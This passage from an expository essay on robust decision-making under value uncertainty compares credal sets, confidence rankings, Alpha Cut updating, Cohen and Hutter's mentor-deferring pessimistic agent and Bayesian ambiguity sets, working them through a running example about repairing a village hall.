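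The designer has to supply an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee may fail if that limit is too low. If the differences last, the limit can't be small. When 30% of the villagers politely said they wanted the repair, the share in favour rose from 40% to 58%, so an agent that asked about it in every round would have an ω of 0.18K. The regret bound then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the average loss may not shrink however long the agent learns. Lasting differences in values have the same effect if the agent treats them as errors about one true reward. Shi and colleagues leave cases with several true rewards to future work.

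## Setting the width by stakes, evidence or the guarantee wanted

An agent with one fixed credal set brings the same doubts to choosing new paint for the village hall as to tearing out its old interior, even though more is at stake in the second decision. Hill, in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, proposes that an agent should hold many nested sets and use a larger one when the stakes are higher.

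### Larger sets for higher stakes

Hill calls the nested sets a confidence ranking. A set supports a statement such as "H3 has a probability below 5%" if the statement is true under every distribution in the set. Larger sets support fewer statements, and the largest support only those the agent is surest of. Hill compares this to a scientific community, where the leading scientists may all accept something that some of their colleagues doubt.

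A function called the cautiousness coefficient then assigns one of these sets to each option according to its stakes. The agent still follows the maximin rule, but finds each option's worst case within the set assigned to it.

In one of Hill's examples, an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay at most $0.1 million for a bet that returns $1 million on black, yet pay much more than $0.10 for a bet that returns $1 on black. The ordinary maximin rule doesn't allow this, because it uses the same set of probabilities for both bets. Hill doesn't consider this irrational, and shows that such a person can't be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

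For the village, the nested sets could be contamination sets around the original best guess. The designer might use a contamination share of 2% for the repair, which the villagers could undo, and 10% for the overhaul, which they couldn't.

| Share | Overhaul / repair, H1–H3 | Choice | Overhaul / repair, H1–H4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for both | 6.0 / 4.4 | Overhaul | 5.8 / 2.4 | Overhaul |
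| 10% for both | −1.8 / 4.0 | Repair | −2.8 / −6.0 | Leave alone |
| 2% for repair, 10% for overhaul | −1.8 / 4.4 | Repair | −2.8 / 2.4 | Repair |

Once H4 is on the list, no single share leads to the repair, but using two different shares does if the one for the repair is below about 4.3%.

Hill also likes that experts supply the confidence ranking while policy makers decide how much confidence a decision requires. The experts only have to say which judgements they are surer of, not how much surer. But somebody still has to choose the 2% and the 10%, because the theory only requires the set for the overhaul to be at least as large as the one for the repair.

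Using different sets for different options can also make an agent choose badly. Suppose a permanent ramp is worth 5 under H1 and H2 and −1 under H3, and a removable ramp is worth 0.1 less under all three, even after counting the benefit of being able to remove it. With the shares above, the permanent ramp has a worst case of 4.4 and the removable one 4.8, so the agent picks the removable ramp even though the permanent one is better whatever the villagers value. Hill describes another version that avoids this by assigning a set to each pair of options. The agent then prefers one option to the other only if it is better under every distribution in that pair's set. But this leaves some pairs unranked, including the overhaul and the repair at a share of 10%.

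### Who measures the stakes?

Hill assumes a precise utility function because the theory is about uncertain facts. The agent in the village doesn't have one, and the stakes depend on which hypothesis is true.

If the agent measures stakes by the largest loss under its best guess, the overhaul and the repair both have zero stakes, since both are gains under H1 and H2. Both options get the narrow set, and the agent overhauls the hall. If it uses the largest loss under any hypothesis on the list, both options have stakes of 100 because of H4. Both get the wide set, and the agent does nothing. To get a sensible answer between these two, the agent would have to decide how seriously to take H3 and H4, which it couldn't do in the first place. The stakes also depend on the units each hypothesis uses.

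A more promising measure is whether the villagers could physically restore the hall to how it was, and at what cost. The answer is the same under every hypothesis, and it justifies a narrower set for the repair. But villagers with H4's values wouldn't agree that removing the new timber undoes a desecration. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the roof leaks, rot may destroy the panelling valued under H3, so a designer who assumes that inaction has no stakes could still lose the old interior.

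### Dropping members that predicted badly

Evidence can also set the width. Ordinary updating never narrows the full triangle, but a rule called Alpha Cut can. It finds the distribution that gave the evidence the highest probability, drops every distribution that gave it less than α times that probability, and updates the rest by Bayes' rule.

Suppose α is 0.5 and seven of the first ten villagers say they would like modern lighting. Those answers are about 4% as probable under H3 as under H2, so the agent discards the distribution that is certain of H3. It keeps distributions that put up to 52% on H3, but updating on the answers reduces that 52% to about 4.4%. The worst cases are then 1.8 for the overhaul and 3.8 for the repair, so the agent repairs the hall even though it started with no idea what the villagers wanted.

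The rule fails when H4 is on the list. Like H1, H4 explains the answers about 94% as well as H2 does, so the rule does not exclude certainty in H4, and the agent leaves the hall alone.

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tested the rule by having simulated players bet 1,000 times on a coin of unknown bias, seeing four new tosses before each bet. With α at 0.75, Alpha Cut did no better than ordinary updating of the same set. Both did about as well as a Bayesian with a flat prior when the coin was close to fair, and worse when it was strongly biased. These results are only weak evidence about the maximin rule, because both players that used sets gave the best case three times as much weight as the worst.

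The rule can also react too strongly to a little evidence and too weakly to a lot. At any α above about 0.505, a single toss can lead a player to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. In the village, with α at 0.75, one villager's yes would lower the highest probability of H3 from 100% to 20%. Conversely, a player that starts with the widest possible set and sees one head puts the probability of heads between 0.75 and 1, and 199 more heads don't change that interval.

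The most striking problem is that the player can accept bets that together are certain to lose. In Peden and colleagues' version, the player applies the cut separately to each outcome it might bet on. After three heads and one tail, its lowest probability is about 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. If a bet on either costs 0.6 and pays 1, the player buys both, spending 1.2 to win 1. A maximin player that used a single cut set for both bets would avoid this loss, because the lowest probabilities of heads and tails in one set can't add up to more than one. But Peden and colleagues point out that Alpha Cut players also risk accepting a series of bets over time that is certain to lose, whichever of the main decision rules they use. A low α reduces this risk in the problems studied so far, but it slows learning. They recommend a rival method called Calibration, which they think has similar problems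 over time but avoids many of the others.

### Keeping the most probable models

An agent can instead keep hypotheses according to their current probability. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that does this with models of the world. It has a mentor, such as a human, who can act on its behalf. At each step the agent

1. ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until their total exceeds a threshold b
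2. finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those models
3. estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs
4. lets the mentor act if that estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. Take any event E that has never happened, such as some catastrophe. The probability that the agent is ever the one to cause it for the first time is at most

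(1 − b)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares that model with a variant that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. It is the prior probability of the variant divided by that of the true model. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but E must be simple enough to compute that the agent's models include the variant.

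The proof relies on this variant. Until E happens, the variant makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If b is high enough to keep the variant in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

The threshold b may have to be extremely high. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping the risk below 5% requires a b of at least 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long period before the agent takes over can raise w, the probability of the true model. If w rose close to 100%, a b of 99.995% would be enough.

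Raising b makes the agent cautious about harmless novelties too, because for every unprecedented event there is a variant in which that event ends all reward. The agent loses this caution only by watching the mentor try something new. As b approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. It can still improve on the mentor's habits. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two familiar actions, and one yields twice the reward, the agent will choose the better one more than half the time.

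A similar threshold for values would be crude. Suppose the agent in the village gives H3 a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest equally between H1 and H2. If b is 99%, the set leaves out H3 and the agent overhauls the hall. If b is 99.95%, the set includes H3 and the agent does nothing. No value of b leads to the repair, because any hypothesis in the set can take all the weight, whereas some other sets limit a hypothesis's weight by its prior probability.

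A deeper difficulty is that Cohen and Hutter's agent observes its reward, and their proofs assume that the true world-model is on its list. If the mentor tries a repair and the reward continues as usual, the agent can rule out every model in which repairs end all reward. The agent in the village learns nothing about H4 from a successful repair, because its reward is hidden. To carry the idea over to values, a designer would need a common unit, a prior that includes the true values, and an assumption about how people's answers or actions reveal what they want. Without observed rewards, the agent might still avoid novelty if the set includes, for every unprecedented action, a hypothesis under which that action is the worst thing possible. The result about matching the mentor would not carry over, because the agent couldn't learn how well it or the mentor was doing.

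### Must the set contain the truth?

Designers often choose a set for its coverage, the probability that it contains the truth, but 95% coverage can be much more than the agent needs. To judge an option safely, the agent only needs the option's worst-case value over the set to be no higher than its true value.

Suppose H3 is true but the agent considers only H1, H2 and H4, with no limit on their weights. The worst case is then −100 for both the overhaul and the repair, while their true values are −90 and −1. Both worst cases are valid lower bounds even though the truth is outside the set, but the bound for the repair is far too low.

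The difference between the width needed for coverage and the width needed for a valid bound grows with the number of things the agent is unsure about. Suppose the villagers' values depend on 100 parameters, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. A ball around the estimates needs a radius of about 11.2 to contain all 100 true parameters with 95% probability. The value of a single option is a weighted sum of the parameters. If the squares of the weights add up to one, the error in the estimated sum also has a standard deviation of one, and subtracting 1.64 from the estimate gives a lower bound that is valid 95% of the time.

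If the agent estimates that the repair is worth 5, the larger ball gives a worst case of −6.2, so the agent leaves the hall alone. A radius of 1.64 gives a worst case of 3.4, so the agent goes ahead. The smaller ball almost certainly doesn't contain the true parameters, which are typically about 10 away from the estimates. But most of that distance comes from errors that don't affect the repair's estimated value.

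### How much smaller the sets can be

Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, works out this saving for uncertain probability distributions. Gupta requires that any decision that satisfies a constraint across the whole set also satisfies it under the true parameters, with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. The constraint must be concave in the parameters, and expected values qualify because they are linear.

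As data accumulates, the smallest convex set that meets this requirement approaches an ellipsoid with a radius of 1.64 standard errors when ε is 5%. With limited data, a radius of √(1/ε − 1), or about 4.4, is always enough. This radius depends only on ε, while the radius needed for coverage grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Because 4.4 has to work for posteriors of any shape, it is no smaller than the coverage radius when there are ten or fewer parameters. With 100 parameters, it is well under half the coverage radius of 11.2, and the repair in the example still has a worst case of 0.6.

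Some other requirements don't allow the smaller set. Gupta proves that protecting against even one particular convex, quadratic constraint takes a set about as large as a region with full coverage. A guarantee that covers all linear constraints at once in repeated samples also takes a set about that large.

Gupta tested the sets on investments in 12 industry portfolios, maximising the average return while limiting the average loss in the worst 10% of months. In simulations with 300 observations, an investor using the sets with full coverage invested nothing once there were about 100 possible market outcomes. An investor using the smaller sets still earned a return close to that of one who ignored the uncertainty, and stayed within the risk limit. The table shows monthly results on real data from 1998 to 2014, with a limit of 6%.

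| Method | Average return | Average loss in worst 10% of months |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Bayesian set | 0.40% | 4.93% |
| Set of the same shape with full coverage | −0.02% | 0.09% |
| Past returns treated as exact | 0.52% | 8.72% |

This is a clear case of overcaution from a set too wide for its purpose. The smaller sets also worked with a fairly bad prior. With 300 observations, the portfolio broke the risk limit more than 10% of the time only once a deliberately misleading prior carried as much weight as about 174 observations.

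*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) applies similar reasoning to policies learned from a fixed record. The agent knows the rewards but is unsure how its actions change the world. It has a prior over the possible transition probabilities, and the opponent can pick the worst ones separately for each state and action. The paper's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a list containing one estimate of each state's value and builds a small set that gives a safe lower bound for that estimate. It then finds the best worst-case policy over the set. If the bound isn't safe for the new policy's state values, the algorithm adds those values to the list, rebuilds the set and finds a new policy. This loop may never finish, in which case the algorithm can fall back on an ordinary Bayesian region with full coverage.

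In a test with one state and one action, the bounds from regions with full coverage were never too high, although the target allowed them to be too high 5% of the time. RSVF's bounds were tighter and were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. In two larger tests, one about controlling an animal population, RSVF again gave the tightest safe bounds, but these were never too high, so even its sets were wider than necessary. An earlier paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), likewise found that Bayesian sets can give much tighter estimates than sets built without a prior.

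### When the agent chooses after seeing the data

The figure of 1.64 standard errors is right for an option chosen before anyone looked at the data. It is too small for the option that looks best in the data, because that option's estimate is probably too high.

Suppose the agent compares 100 possible uses for the hall, each with a true value of 0, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Subtracting 1.64 still leaves a supposed lower bound of about 0.9, and the bound for the chosen use is above the true value 99.4% of the time. The margin needed for 95% confidence therefore depends on how many options the agent compares.

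| What the agent chooses among | Standard errors to subtract |
|---|---|
| One option fixed in advance | 1.64 |
| 100 options with independent errors | 3.3 |
| Every possible weighting of 100 parameters | 11.2 |

Full coverage is sometimes necessary. An agent that can design any option it likes may find one that exploits the errors in all 100 parameters together, and it then needs the full 11.2.

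A Bayesian agent can avoid the larger margins if its prior is right. Once it has the data, its choice reveals nothing more about the true values, so the posterior probability applies to the chosen option as well as to any other. If most uses for the hall are worth about the same under its prior, unusually high estimates move back towards the average in the posterior. Gupta shows that the guarantee can fail if the agent uses information that isn't in its posterior, such as a second survey consulted only to break a tie. The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, so it offers no protection if the prior is badly wrong about the villagers.

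With a lot of data, the prior matters less. Gupta proves that if there is a single best decision and the constraints are linear, the smaller sets eventually meet the same target in repeated samples, whatever the true parameters are, because the agent's choice settles on the best decision and stops following the noise. This result doesn't cover the 100 equally good uses for the hall, because no single one is best.

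A simpler precaution is to split the data. The agent can use half of the villagers' answers to pick an option and the other half to calculate that option's lower bound. Because the option is chosen without using the second half, 1.64 standard errors is enough again. The standard error is larger with half the answers, so this comes to about 2.3 of the original standard errors, however many options the agent searched. But splitting the data can't correct for polite answers, which would affect both halves.
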